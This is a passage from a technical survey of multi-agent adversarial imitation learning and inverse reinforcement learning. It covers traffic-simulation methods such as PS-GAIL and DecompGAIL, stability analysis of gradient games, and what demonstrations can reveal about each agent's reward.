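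The critic outputs a score instead of a probability, and training maximises the difference between its average scores on recorded and learned driving. If the two kinds of driving match, this difference is zero for every possible critic. The data then give no basis for choosing one critic over another, so the method recovers no meaningful reward. The number of controlled cars grows by 10 every 200 iterations, reaching 100 in the final phase, so that the environment doesn't change too much at once.

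The recordings cover 45 minutes of traffic on each of two American highways. In simulations with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds than single-agent GAIL did over 20 seconds, especially towards the end. It also had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced more of the recorded cars with controlled ones, the single-agent policy got worse much faster than PS-GAIL did. They plot these results but do not give the error figures.

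PS-GAIL's cars still crash and leave the road more often than a simulator's user would like. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) address this in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* with reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which adds the designer's own penalties, for example for collisions, to the learned reward. They prove that the imitation method's convergence guarantees still hold, and report better results both for individual cars and for the traffic as a whole. However, the penalties reflect the designer's preferences rather than those of the recorded drivers. Real drivers sometimes brake hard, so a penalty that stops simulated drivers from doing so makes the traffic safer than the recordings but less realistic.

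### Penalties for a neighbour's mistakes

*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of PS-GAIL's instability to its discriminator's input. If a simulated car drives well while two cars near it collide, a discriminator that takes in the whole neighbourhood gives the well-driven car a low score, because such collisions hardly ever occur in the recordings. This noise gets worse in dense traffic because the number of pairs of neighbours grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours.

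Guo and colleagues trained PS-GAIL with discriminators that took as input the 5 nearest neighbours, the 10 nearest, or all neighbours within 60 metres. As the number of neighbours increased, the discriminator's average score for the learned driving fell and its scores varied more. The simulation also became less realistic.

Their remedy, decomposed multi-agent GAIL (DecompGAIL), splits the discriminator. One part, $S_i$, judges car $i$ against the map alone, and another, $I_{ij}$, judges car $i$ together with a single neighbour $j$. No part sees two neighbours at once. The reward is

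$$r_i = -\log(1-S_i) - \sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij} = 10\,e^{-d_{ij}/2.5},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the cars and the two constants are the values that worked best. If distances are in metres, a neighbour 5 metres away has a weight of 1.35 and one 20 metres away has a weight of only 0.003. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it does not improve its own score at their expense. With all neighbours within 60 metres included, the average score stayed near 0.5 and varied little.

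The split keeps a car from being blamed for a collision between two others, but the car is still blamed when a neighbour swerves into it, because $I_{ij}$ falls whichever of the two is at fault. The split also hides some legitimate reasons for a driver's action. For example, a driver may brake early because a third car is about to cut in front of the car ahead, which depends on how those two cars are moving relative to each other.

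Guo and colleagues evaluated the method on recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with up to 128 road users per scene. Waymo's realism score combines speeds, distances, collisions and road departures. DecompGAIL raised it from 0.7836 for the cloned starting policy to 0.7889 on a sample of validation scenes. The score was 0.7772 without the pairwise part, 0.7801 without the map part, and 0.7819 with equal weights for near and distant neighbours. All three scores are lower than that of the cloned policy, which had no adversarial training. The distance weights therefore matter as much as the split, and a user who chooses them badly may get better results without the discriminator.

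DecompGAIL had the highest realism score on Waymo's public leaderboard in September 2025, with 0.7864 against 0.7858 for the next method. However, its simulated paths were further from the recorded ones than most competitors' paths were. Guo and colleagues attribute this distance to their objective, which matches the overall distribution of behaviour rather than each recorded path.

### Fighters with few recorded fights

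Recordings of close interaction are often scarcer than recordings of individuals. Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *MAAIP*, where they applied MAGAIL to physically simulated fighters in boxing and Qwankido, a Sino-Vietnamese martial art. They had a few minutes of recordings of people moving alone and only short clips of people fighting each other.

Their method trains a motion discriminator on the solo recordings and, for each fighter, an interaction discriminator on the fights. The motion discriminator receives data on only the fighter's own body, while the interaction discriminator also receives data on the opponent. Each fighter's policy learns from a weighted sum of the two discriminators' rewards. The solo recordings supply a larger repertoire of movements, and the fights show when to use them. Younes and colleagues can also add hand-written rewards to make a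 fighter more aggressive or defensive, which is useful in a video game but goes beyond imitation.

### Which methods leave a reusable reward

GAIL yields only a policy, as *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) also notes. Every method in the table that builds on GAIL has the same limit, regardless of how many agents it can handle.

| Situation | Method | Reusable reward or only policies |
|---|---|---|
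| Many agents, few demonstrations or a slow simulator | MA-DAAC with one discriminator per agent | Reward; it trained new policies well in the same game |
| Agents that respond to what they expect others to do | CoDAIL | Only policies |
| Different aims in one dataset | MA-AIRL with latent variables | Reward that depends on $z$; checked only by plots and policies |
| Many similar drivers | PS-GAIL | Only policies |
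| Known rules that the learners keep breaking | RAIL | Only policies; the designer writes the added penalties |
| Dense traffic in which neighbours' errors distort the scores | DecompGAIL | Only policies |
| Close physical contests with few joint recordings | MAAIP | Only policies |

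## Keeping training stable when the agents' interests conflict

Every adversarial method described so far trains several networks at once, and each network's target depends on what the others currently do. Three things can keep such training from settling:

- Each policy competes with its discriminator. Whenever the policy improves, the discriminator changes, and with it the reward. This happens with a single agent too.
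- Each agent's environment changes while the others learn. A route that got the runner past the blocker in one batch may fail in the next. This happens even among agents that cooperate.
- The agents' learned rewards may oppose one another, so that each gain for the runner gives the blocker a reason to undo it.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the interactions between several changing policies add to the usual oscillation between generator and discriminator.

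In adversarial imitation, the agents' training rewards conflict less often than their real interests do. If the discriminators take the joint action as input and are optimal for the current policies, all agents receive the same training reward, as the analysis of MA-AIRL showed. The runner and the blocker are then both rewarded for reproducing the demonstrated contest. Rewards can still conflict when the discriminators are inaccurate, when each one takes only its own agent's observations as input, or when someone trains new policies on the finished rewards. The zero-sum form of MAGAIL makes the rewards conflict from the start.

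It is hard to say how much conflict adds to the instability, because controlled comparisons are scarce. None of the imitation papers discussed here changes only whether the agents' rewards agree while keeping the physics, the number of agents, the optimiser and the amount of data fixed. The nearest evidence comes from *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), in which drones learned to race with known rewards and no discriminator. The training curves of two competing drones varied more than those of a drone trained alone, and the lead passed back and forth between the two competitors. All three runs still produced competitive policies. But the lone drone also had a more detailed reward, so the opponent may not be the only cause of the variation.

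*Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* tests the same methods on the competitive game Keep-Away and two cooperative games. It measures progress by scaling each agent's score so that random play is 0 and expert play is 1, then averaging over the agents. If the learned runner scores 1.3 and the learned blocker 0.7, the average is 1, the same as for expert play. A contest in which the lead keeps changing could therefore look stable on this measure.

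### The simplest contest

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. Let both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x' = x - \eta y,\qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ that is only half a per cent per step, but after 100 steps the distance has grown 1.64 times. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. A smaller step only slows the drift: with $\eta = 0.01$ and ten times as many steps, the players go round about as far and the distance grows by 5 per cent.

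*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this result and compares it with other update rules. If the players alternate, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, they circle the equilibrium at a bounded distance but never reach it. They do converge with extrapolation, in which they first compute where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their original position using the gradients at that point. The table starts from $x=1$, $y=0$ and adds two penalties that matter later in this section. The figures for the penalties and the range for alternating steps follow from the same kind of arithmetic.

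| Update rule, with $\eta = 0.1$ | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| The players alternate | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Both at once; the $y$ player pays a penalty of $\tfrac12 y^2$ | 0.01 |
| Both at once; each player pays a small penalty, $0.05x^2$ or $0.05y^2$ | 0.61 |

According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people who train generative adversarial networks mostly use alternating steps. MAGAIL partly alternates too, since it updates the discriminators before the policies. But all the policies learn from the same batch, which the old policies produced, so they update simultaneously with respect to each other. If the runner's and the blocker's rewards are opposed, the rule in the first row applies to their contest.

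Some of this carries over to neural policies. Gidel and colleagues point out that noise does not cause the oscillation, so larger batches will not stop it. The growth rate does not carry over, because the product $xy$ has no curvature and exactly one equilibrium, whereas the losses of neural networks are curved and may have no equilibrium. Probabilities also have to stay between 0 and 1, so a diverging contest between two policies would show up as swings between extremes, such as a runner that always goes left for a while and then always goes right. The calculation shows that gradient steps can fail even in a very simple game, but not that they will fail in a given game.

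### What the convergence proofs cover

Several proofs show that adversarial imitation with a single agent converges under certain conditions. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) reviews the earlier ones. Without strong assumptions, they guaranteed only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may still be poor. Proofs that training reaches the best policy needed linear-type dynamics and rewards. One of these, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020), allows very wide neural networks but, according to Guan and colleagues, guarantees only that training reaches the neighbourhood of an optimum.

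Guan and colleagues do not require linear dynamics, but they do require finite numbers of states and actions. Their algorithm trains the reward almost to its optimum before each policy step. The main condition is that the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. A penalty on those parameters can ensure this, much as the penalty on $y$ does in the table above. The error after $T$ policy steps is then proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ for most of the optimisers they study, so halving it takes four times as many steps. For one variant of trust region policy optimisation, the error is proportional to $1/T$.

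These guarantees are weaker in practice than they look. Some of the bounds contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma = 0.99$. Because of the penalty, the learner may still fall short of the expert by as much as the penalty's maximum value. The algorithm also draws fresh expert data at every reward step, while most users have a fixed set of recordings.

None of these proofs covers several learning agents, because they assume a fixed rule for the next state, and the runner has no such rule while the blocker is learning. Even a team with one shared discriminator falls outside the theorem. Guan and colleagues' basic version lets the policy assign any probabilities to the possible actions, but agents that choose independently can reach only product policies, which do not form a convex set. In the corridor, for example, an even mixture of "both left" and "both right" is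 not a product policy. Song and colleagues prove that the experts' policies solve MAGAIL's objective, but not that training finds them. There appears to be no convergence proof for adversarial imitation among agents with opposed rewards.

### Remedies, in the order to try them

**Cloned starting policies** take little effort and need no change to the training loop. The first batch already resembles the recordings, so the discriminator cannot immediately tell the two apart, and every agent starts with partners that behave roughly like the experts. The best measurements of this effect come from *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), a benchmark based on the tabletop game Klask. Each player steers a magnetic peg, tries to hit a ball into the opponent's goal, and must keep its own peg out of the goals.

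In one experiment, Sohm and colleagues trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning and tested them against a frozen expert. When only goals earned a reward, starting from a cloned policy cut the share of episodes ending with the policy's own peg in a goal from 34 to 13 per cent. Two of the five runs that started from random policies collapsed into this error, and none of the five cloned runs did. Results varied so much between runs that only the increase in episode length, from 98 to 136 steps, was statistically clear. When the reward also scored ball contact and position, they detected no effect from cloning. A discriminator also gives a reward at every step, so cloning may matter little while that reward is informative but a lot when it is nearly flat.

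A clone that predicts the expert's actions better is not necessarily a better starting point. When Sohm and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 80,000 steps to 5 million, the share of the variance in the expert's actions that the clone explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but the clone's results in play did not improve. Cloning is also not always needed. Jeon and colleagues started from random policies and still matched the experts in the small games. They guessed that cloning would have made little difference, but did not test this.

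Centralised critics, like those in MACK, deal with the changing environment by making each policy's gradient less noisy. They cannot stop the circling, because the players in the $xy$ game already have exact gradients and still drift apart. Song and colleagues never tested their method without the centralised critic, so its contribution is unknown. Jeon and colleagues added a simpler aid, rescaling the advantages within each batch, and report that it greatly stabilised the same optimiser, but they give no figures.

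**Slowing or freezing the discriminator** helps keep the reward from becoming nearly the same for every action. Suppose the discriminator has learned to recognise almost everything the policy does, and outputs 0.01 for a bad action and 0.02 for a better one. MAGAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then 0.010 for the bad action and 0.020 for the better one, a difference of only 0.010. MA-AIRL's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is −4.60 and −3.89, a difference about 70 times as large. Users of MAGAIL therefore have more reason to slow or freeze the discriminator.

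Published methods differ on whether to hold the discriminator back or let it learn faster than the policies. Sohm and colleagues stop updating the discriminator whenever it recognises more than 75 per cent of the learner's samples. Jeon and colleagues give the discriminators of MAGAIL and MA-AIRL a learning rate ten times that of the policies. Guan and colleagues' theorem also requires a discriminator close to its optimum, but with a penalty that limits how sharp it can become. Neither experimental paper measures the effect of its choice.

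**Gradient penalties** limit how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies them in an example almost identical to the $xy$ game. All the real data lie at zero, the generator produces a single point $x$, and the discriminator's score for that point is $yx$. The slope of this score is $y$, so penalizing the squared slope penalizes $y^2$. In the table above, such a penalty reduces the distance to 0.01.

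Whether a penalty makes training converge depends on the slope it pulls the discriminator towards. The summary in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reports that unpenalised training goes round in stable cycles in this example, and that training with WGAN-GP, a popular penalty, does not converge either. WGAN-GP pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator even after it has matched the data. Training does converge when noise is added to the inputs or when a penalty pulls the slope to 0. The general proof for zero-slope penalties holds only close to the equilibrium and with small learning rates.

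There is little evidence from settings with several agents. Jeon and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large discriminator weights with a bonus for outputs near 0.5. They report much better imitation and rewards, but again give no numbers. In any case, a penalty on the discriminator does not address the contest between the runner and the blocker.

**An entropy bonus** for the policies can stabilize that contest. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is to play heads half the time, and near it a policy's entropy falls with the square of the distance between its probability of heads and one half. The bonus therefore works like the small penalties in the last row of the table, which turn growth into convergence.

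But the bonus pulls the policy towards random play even when the experts' play is not random. Suppose an expert keeps left 95 per cent of the time and the policy trains on MA-AIRL's reward. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the value Jeon and colleagues used, the policy settles at 94.9 per cent, but with a weight of 1 it settles at 81 per cent. A user can therefore raise the weight early in training and lower it later, but a high final weight makes the imitation worse.

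Reusing old data can stabilise both the discriminators and the policies. A discriminator that trains on a buffer of past behaviour, as in MA-DAAC, changes less when the policies change. The buffer contains steps by opponents whose policies have since changed, but MA-DAAC's critic uses the current policies to estimate the value of the next state, so its estimates do not rely on opponents continuing to follow their old policies.

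The policies can also train against old opponents. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), which studies a competitive game with known rewards, shows why this may be necessary. One agent's win rate against a random opponent rose and then collapsed, but its win rate against its training partner did not reveal this. Replacing the partner with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes prevented the collapse.

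This remedy needs to be adapted for imitation. If the runner meets a random blocker, it will reach situations that never occur in the recordings, and its discriminator will give it low rewards for them. Cloned blockers or earlier versions of the learned blocker are safer. Sohm and colleagues used earlier versions when training their expert, choosing recent ones more often.

### A stable loss and a collapsed game

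Sohm and colleagues also trained GAIL on Klask, for about 5 million steps. Besides freezing the discriminator, they ran fewer simulations in parallel and gave goals extra weight. The policy drifted passively to the centre of the board, although judging by the discriminator's loss and accuracy alone, it was almost indistinguishable from the expert. The loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 0.5, and the accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent.

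| | Clone against clone | GAIL against GAIL | GAIL against clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals ratio | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 47% | 31% | 38% |
| Episodes that ended with the player's peg in a goal | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Average length in steps | 147 | 104 | 128 |

The goals ratio is a poor measure of skill in the first two columns. If it compares goals scored with goals conceded, two copies of the same policy should get about 1 however well they play. The difference between 1.14 and 1.05 is also much smaller than the spread of 0.28 across repeated evaluations of the clones. GAIL seems to have done better against the clone, which again shows that beating a clone is not evidence of good imitation.

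The expert never commanded a speed above 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while GAIL's policy commanded its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65 per cent of steps. A rule that attributed every command above 0.5 to the learner would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the discriminator received the commands in these units, its low accuracy means that it failed to learn the most obvious difference in the data. The freezing rule may have contributed, because it stops the discriminator from learning just when it begins to succeed.

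Sohm and colleagues then changed only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's output. The output always rose as the peg came closer, so the discriminator had learned something true about good play, but the output rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, the policy gets 0.69 per step far from the ball and only about 0.05 more next to it. They do not claim that this flat reward caused the collapse, because the difference in speeds could also be responsible. They trained only one GAIL policy, so the experiment does not show how often this collapse happens.

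It does suggest what to look for in other games:

- The loss is near 0.69, but positions, speeds or the ways in which episodes end differ from the recordings.
- The policy's actions sit at the edge of the permitted range. The learner and the experts should have the same limits.
- A simple rule, or a new discriminator trained from scratch on the finished policies, separates learned from recorded play more accurately than the discriminator used in training.
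- The reward hardly changes when one varies a feature that clearly matters, such as the distance to the ball.
- Only games between jointly trained policies support the claim of progress. Fixed opponents, including the clones and earlier versions, give an independent check.
- The result comes from a single training run.

### Doing without the adversarial game

Some newer methods avoid these problems by removing the discriminator. Multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL), which Haynam and colleagues published in 2025, is a form of inverse soft Q-learning. For each agent, it learns a function $Q_i(s,a_i)$, the long-run value of an action averaged over what the others do. This function determines both a policy, through the logistic formula of LQRE with $\lambda = 1$, and a reward, equal to the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state. Training can therefore adjust each agent's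 function until its policy fits the recordings, instead of training a policy and a reward against each other.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also does without the simulator. Its method, multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning, assumes that agent $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of features of the state it arrives in, $r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^\top w_i$. All agents share the features $\Phi$, and the weights $w_i$ represent how much agent $i$ values each one. A second network, $\Psi_i(s,a_i)$, predicts the discounted total of future features after the agent takes action $a_i$, so $\Psi_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i$ is the value of that action.

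Training alternates between two tasks. One adjusts $\Psi_i$ and $w_i$ so that the recorded actions have higher values than the alternatives. The other makes the predictions consistent from one recorded step to the next:

$$\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t}) \approx \Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1}).$$

The other agents appear only as they behaved in the recordings, so their behaviour never changes. This removes all three sources of instability. It also lets the method work without a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to recordings of pairs of mice foraging together.

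They compared the three methods in games with two agents and discrete actions. Simple Spread is cooperative, and Simple Push is the runner-and-blocker game with one landmark. In Gems, each agent can collect its own gems for a reward of 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. Half of the Gems recordings show cooperative experts and half show competitive ones. The table gives average returns over three training runs, and higher is better.

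| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, blocker | Simple Push, runner | Gems | Purple share of collected gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −21.6 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 | 50% |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 | 0% |
| MAMQL | −28.1 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 | 51% |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 | 45% |

MA-AIRL comes close to the experts in the cooperative game and has the worst results in the other two. This fits the view that conflict makes adversarial training harder, but the games differ in many other ways, and the paper doesn't report scores for random play, which would put the gaps between MA-AIRL and the experts on a common scale. MA-AIRL failed consistently in Gems, where all three runs ended in purely competitive play with almost identical returns. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove success, since training can reliably settle on only half of the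 recorded behaviour.

MAMQL does not support continuous actions, and its published training procedure still requires running policies in the environment. It also obtains explicit rewards in a separate step, and these correlated poorly with the true rewards in the three games, although the policies often played well. The Pearson correlation was between −0.14 and 0.14 for MAMQL, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for MA-UITD and 0.18 to 0.64 for MA-AIRL.

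MA-UITD learns only from recorded episodes, so it cannot practise outside them. When an adversarial learner strays from the recorded paths, it generates data there, and its discriminator can push it back. Zhang and colleagues warn that MA-UITD's rewards for unrecorded states depend mostly on the regularisation and the choice of network. They used between 500 and 4,000 recorded episodes per game, compared with 100 to 400 in Song and colleagues' experiments. The method also assumes that each agent predicts the others' behaviour correctly, and it cannot represent a penalty for an action, such as one for using fuel, unless the next state records it.

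In their continuous-action experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested only MA-UITD, which did worst in the competitive game, Simple Push. The blocker scored −2.29 compared with the expert's −0.06, and the runner scored −8.61 compared with −6.71. Removing the adversarial game makes training easier to control, but competitive behaviour can still be hard to imitate.

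## Establishing what the demonstrations reveal about each agent's reward

Even when training is stable and the policies imitate well, the learned rewards may be wrong, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. If two sets of rewards predict the same recordings, no algorithm can choose between them from recordings alone, however many there are. A simulator doesn't help, because it shows how the environment responds to an action, not what the experts would have done in unrecorded situations. We can therefore trust a statement such as "the blocker is rewarded for standing near the landmark" only if it holds for every reward that fits the recordings, or if other evidence rules out the rewards for which it fails.

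### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Recordings do not determine the scale of a reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational agent with small rewards looks exactly like an erratic agent with large ones. The sizes of learned rewards therefore can't be compared between agents. If the runner's learned reward for reaching the landmark is 10 and the blocker's reward for stopping it is 5, the runner may care more, or it may make fewer mistakes. The scale also matters when training new policies on a learned reward with an entropy bonus. If the reward is half as large as it should be relative to the bonus, an agent that should choose the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time will choose it only 75 per cent of the time.

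Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, also goes unnoticed in games. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that it leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential $\Phi_i$. The added terms cancel along an infinite trajectory, as they do for a single agent, so no agent's gain from deviating changes. (If episodes stop after 50 steps, the potential of the final state remains with a weight of $\gamma^{50}$, about 0.6 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the result is only approximate.)

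Separate potentials can hide how the agents' rewards are related. Teammates who share a reward can have learned rewards that differ in most states, and two opponents' learned rewards need not sum to zero even when their true rewards do.

A reward may also contain terms that the agent's own actions cannot affect. A runner who enjoys sunshine behaves like one who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. In a game with a single move, these terms include every term that depends only on the other agents' actions. Longer games have fewer such terms, because an agent can influence the state and, through it, what the others do later.

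### Teammates, rivals or neither

A small made-up game shows how much this last ambiguity can leave undetermined. Two agents each choose action A or B once, simultaneously. In a very large set of recordings, each picks A with probability 0.731, independently of the other. The table gives three possible explanations, with agent 1's reward first in each cell.

| Reward | Both pick A | Only agent 1 picks A | Only agent 2 picks A | Both pick B |
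|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private: 1 for one's own A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shared: 1 for each A, paid to both | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Zero-sum: own A minus the other's A | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In every row, an agent earns exactly 1 more by picking A than by picking B, whatever the other agent does. An agent with rationality 1 therefore picks A with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.731$ in both the logistic quantal response equilibrium (LQRE) and the LSBRE on which MA-AIRL rests. Under all three rewards, both agents pick A in 53 per cent of recordings, only agent 1 does in 20 per cent, only agent 2 does in 20 per cent, and neither does in 7 per cent, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether the agents are on the same team.

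MA-AIRL would produce the same reward estimate in all three cases. At convergence, its $f_i$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is −0.31 for A and −1.31 for B. These values differ by 1, so $f_i$ is the private reward minus a constant. A user who took $f_i$ as the agent's full reward would conclude that two teammates are indifferent to each other's success, and that two rivals are too.

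Yu and colleagues took the high correlation between separately learned rewards as a sign that MA-AIRL can discover cooperation. In this game, each agent's learned reward depends only on its own choice, and the choices are independent, so the correlation between the learned rewards is zero. It is zero whether the true rewards are private (a correlation of 0), shared (1) or opposed (−1). A high correlation does not prove cooperation either, because the rewards of two strangers walking to the same bus stop rise together even though neither cares whether the other arrives.

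The games that Yu and colleagues used last many steps, so their recordings may contain evidence of a shared goal, such as an agent leaving the nearest landmark to a teammate. A correlation between rewards does not separate that evidence from coincidental movement. A better test would include agents with separate goals that happen to move together, and check whether the method gives a different result for them than for agents that share a goal.

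To separate the three explanations, we need a situation in which one agent can affect the other's reward. Suppose agent 1 can set a switch that fixes agent 2's action. With a private reward, agent 2's action doesn't affect agent 1's reward, so agent 1 sets the switch to A half the time. With a shared reward it chooses A for agent 2 in 73 per cent of cases, and with a zero-sum reward in 27 per cent. Recordings in which agents can give up some of their own reward to help or hinder one another could provide similar evidence. Replacing agent 2 with a different player would not, because agent 1 still gains exactly 1 from its own A under all three rewards.

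### Rewards that turn one game into another

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. They first assume that the experts play a Nash equilibrium exactly. Rewards are then feasible if no expert could gain by deviating alone. This condition restricts an agent's reward only when all the other agents act as they did in the demonstrations.

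The paper's example is the stag hunt, in which each of two hunters chooses to hunt stag or hare. Suppose each earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. The recorded hunters always choose stag. A reward is feasible as long as neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. A hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare can therefore take any value. The table compares the true game with two feasible alternatives from the paper.

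| Game | Both stag | Stag, hare | Hare, stag | Both hare | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both stag; both hare |
| Alternative 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Both stag |
| Alternative 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | Both stag; either one alone hunting hare |

New policies trained on the last row could settle on one hunter choosing stag and the other hare. In the true game both would earn nothing, and the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching. The loss can build up in a longer game. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which the first joint move determines the state for all later steps, so one bad first move can reduce an agent's reward at every later step. The Nash gap is then of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

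Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more reassuring result for games with a single move. They infer each agent's reward separately and then train its new policy, keeping the other agents fixed at their recorded behaviour in both steps. They prove that the resulting joint policy is close to an equilibrium of the true game if the recorded joint policy was. This is compatible with the earlier result: in the stag hunt, a hunter who trains against a partner that always hunts stag never encounters the unrestricted rewards. The problem arises when all the policies train together on the learned rewards and can move away from the recorded equilibrium.

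Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that the rewards they infer reveal little about the game. Each agent's inferred reward doesn't depend on the others' actions, so it amounts to a single row of the payoff table or a weighted mix of rows. They note that such methods can recover a cooperative game when the original was Chicken, in which each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other.

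These limits come from the demonstrations, so they also apply to rewards trained by a discriminator. MA-AIRL's ideal solution avoids alternative 2, because a reward that ignores the other hunter cannot create new equilibria. But that reward also gives the hunter no reason to switch to hare when the other hunter does, although the hunter should switch in the true game.

### What mistakes add

Perfect play provides only inequalities, such as "stag is at least as good as hare". If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, the frequency of a mistake also shows how costly it is. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to entropy-regularised games, in which the experts play an LQRE. Write $\mu$ and $\nu$ for the two agents' policies and $\tau$ for the temperature, which is the inverse of rationality. Agent 1's reward then has to satisfy

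$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,R_1(s,a,b) = \tau\log\mu(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

$V$ can be any function of the state, which is the freedom of potential shaping again. Once $V$ and $\tau$ are chosen, the right-hand side is known, and the equation determines the reward for each of agent 1's actions averaged over agent 2's actions, but not the individual rewards in that average. With five actions per agent, as in Simple Push, agent 1 has 25 unknown rewards in every state and only five averages to determine them.

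MA-AIRL's ideal solution, $f_1 = \log\mu$, satisfies this equation with $V = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. Of all the rewards with the right averages, the discriminator therefore learns one that does not vary with the other agent's action. This results from how the discriminator works and is not evidence that the agents ignore one another.

Mistakes can still rule out a good deal. In the preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi consider stag hunters with rationality 0.5 and 1, who hunt stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Let $x$ be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $y$ the same gain when the other hunts hare. If both hunters have the same payoffs and their rationality is known, their behaviour gives two equations:

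$$0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58,\qquad 0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14.$$

The solution is approximately $x = 3$ and $y = -1$, as in the true game. This rules out both false games in the table. (The preprint omits a minus sign in its solution.) The calculation works because the two hunters differ in rationality. If they were equally rational and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and many payoffs would fit.

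Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but this is true only with enough randomness. Two stag hunters with rationality 5 could almost always hunt stag in one equilibrium and almost always hunt hare in another. The equation for the average reward holds in either case, but solving the game again with the recovered rewards may still lead to the wrong equilibrium.

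Inferring rewards also takes a lot of data when experts rarely make mistakes. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any joint action in any state, and that experts take every action with at least some minimum probability. In the preprint, the bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of that minimum, so halving the minimum multiplies the bound by 16. The experts that people most want to imitate are often nearly deterministic, which makes their rewards especially hard to infer.

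### When a zero-sum reward is unique

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for a two-player zero-sum game to have only one possible reward. It assumes that the players are in an LQRE with known rationality. Player 1's payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the joint action, $Q(a,b) = \phi(a,b)^\top\theta$, and player 2's payoff is $-Q(a,b)$.

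If player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$, the ratios between their action probabilities give $m+n-2$ linear equations for the $d$ weights $\theta$. The weights are unique if and only if $d$ of these equations are linearly independent. With five actions each there are eight equations, so the method can determine at most eight weights, far fewer than the 25 entries of an unrestricted payoff table. The condition fails if any feature has the same value for every joint action, because such a feature cannot influence behaviour.

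When the condition holds, Liao and colleagues estimate the action probabilities from the recordings and solve the equations by least squares. When it fails, they construct a set meant to contain all the weights that fit. They extend the approach to Markov games by also estimating the dynamics.

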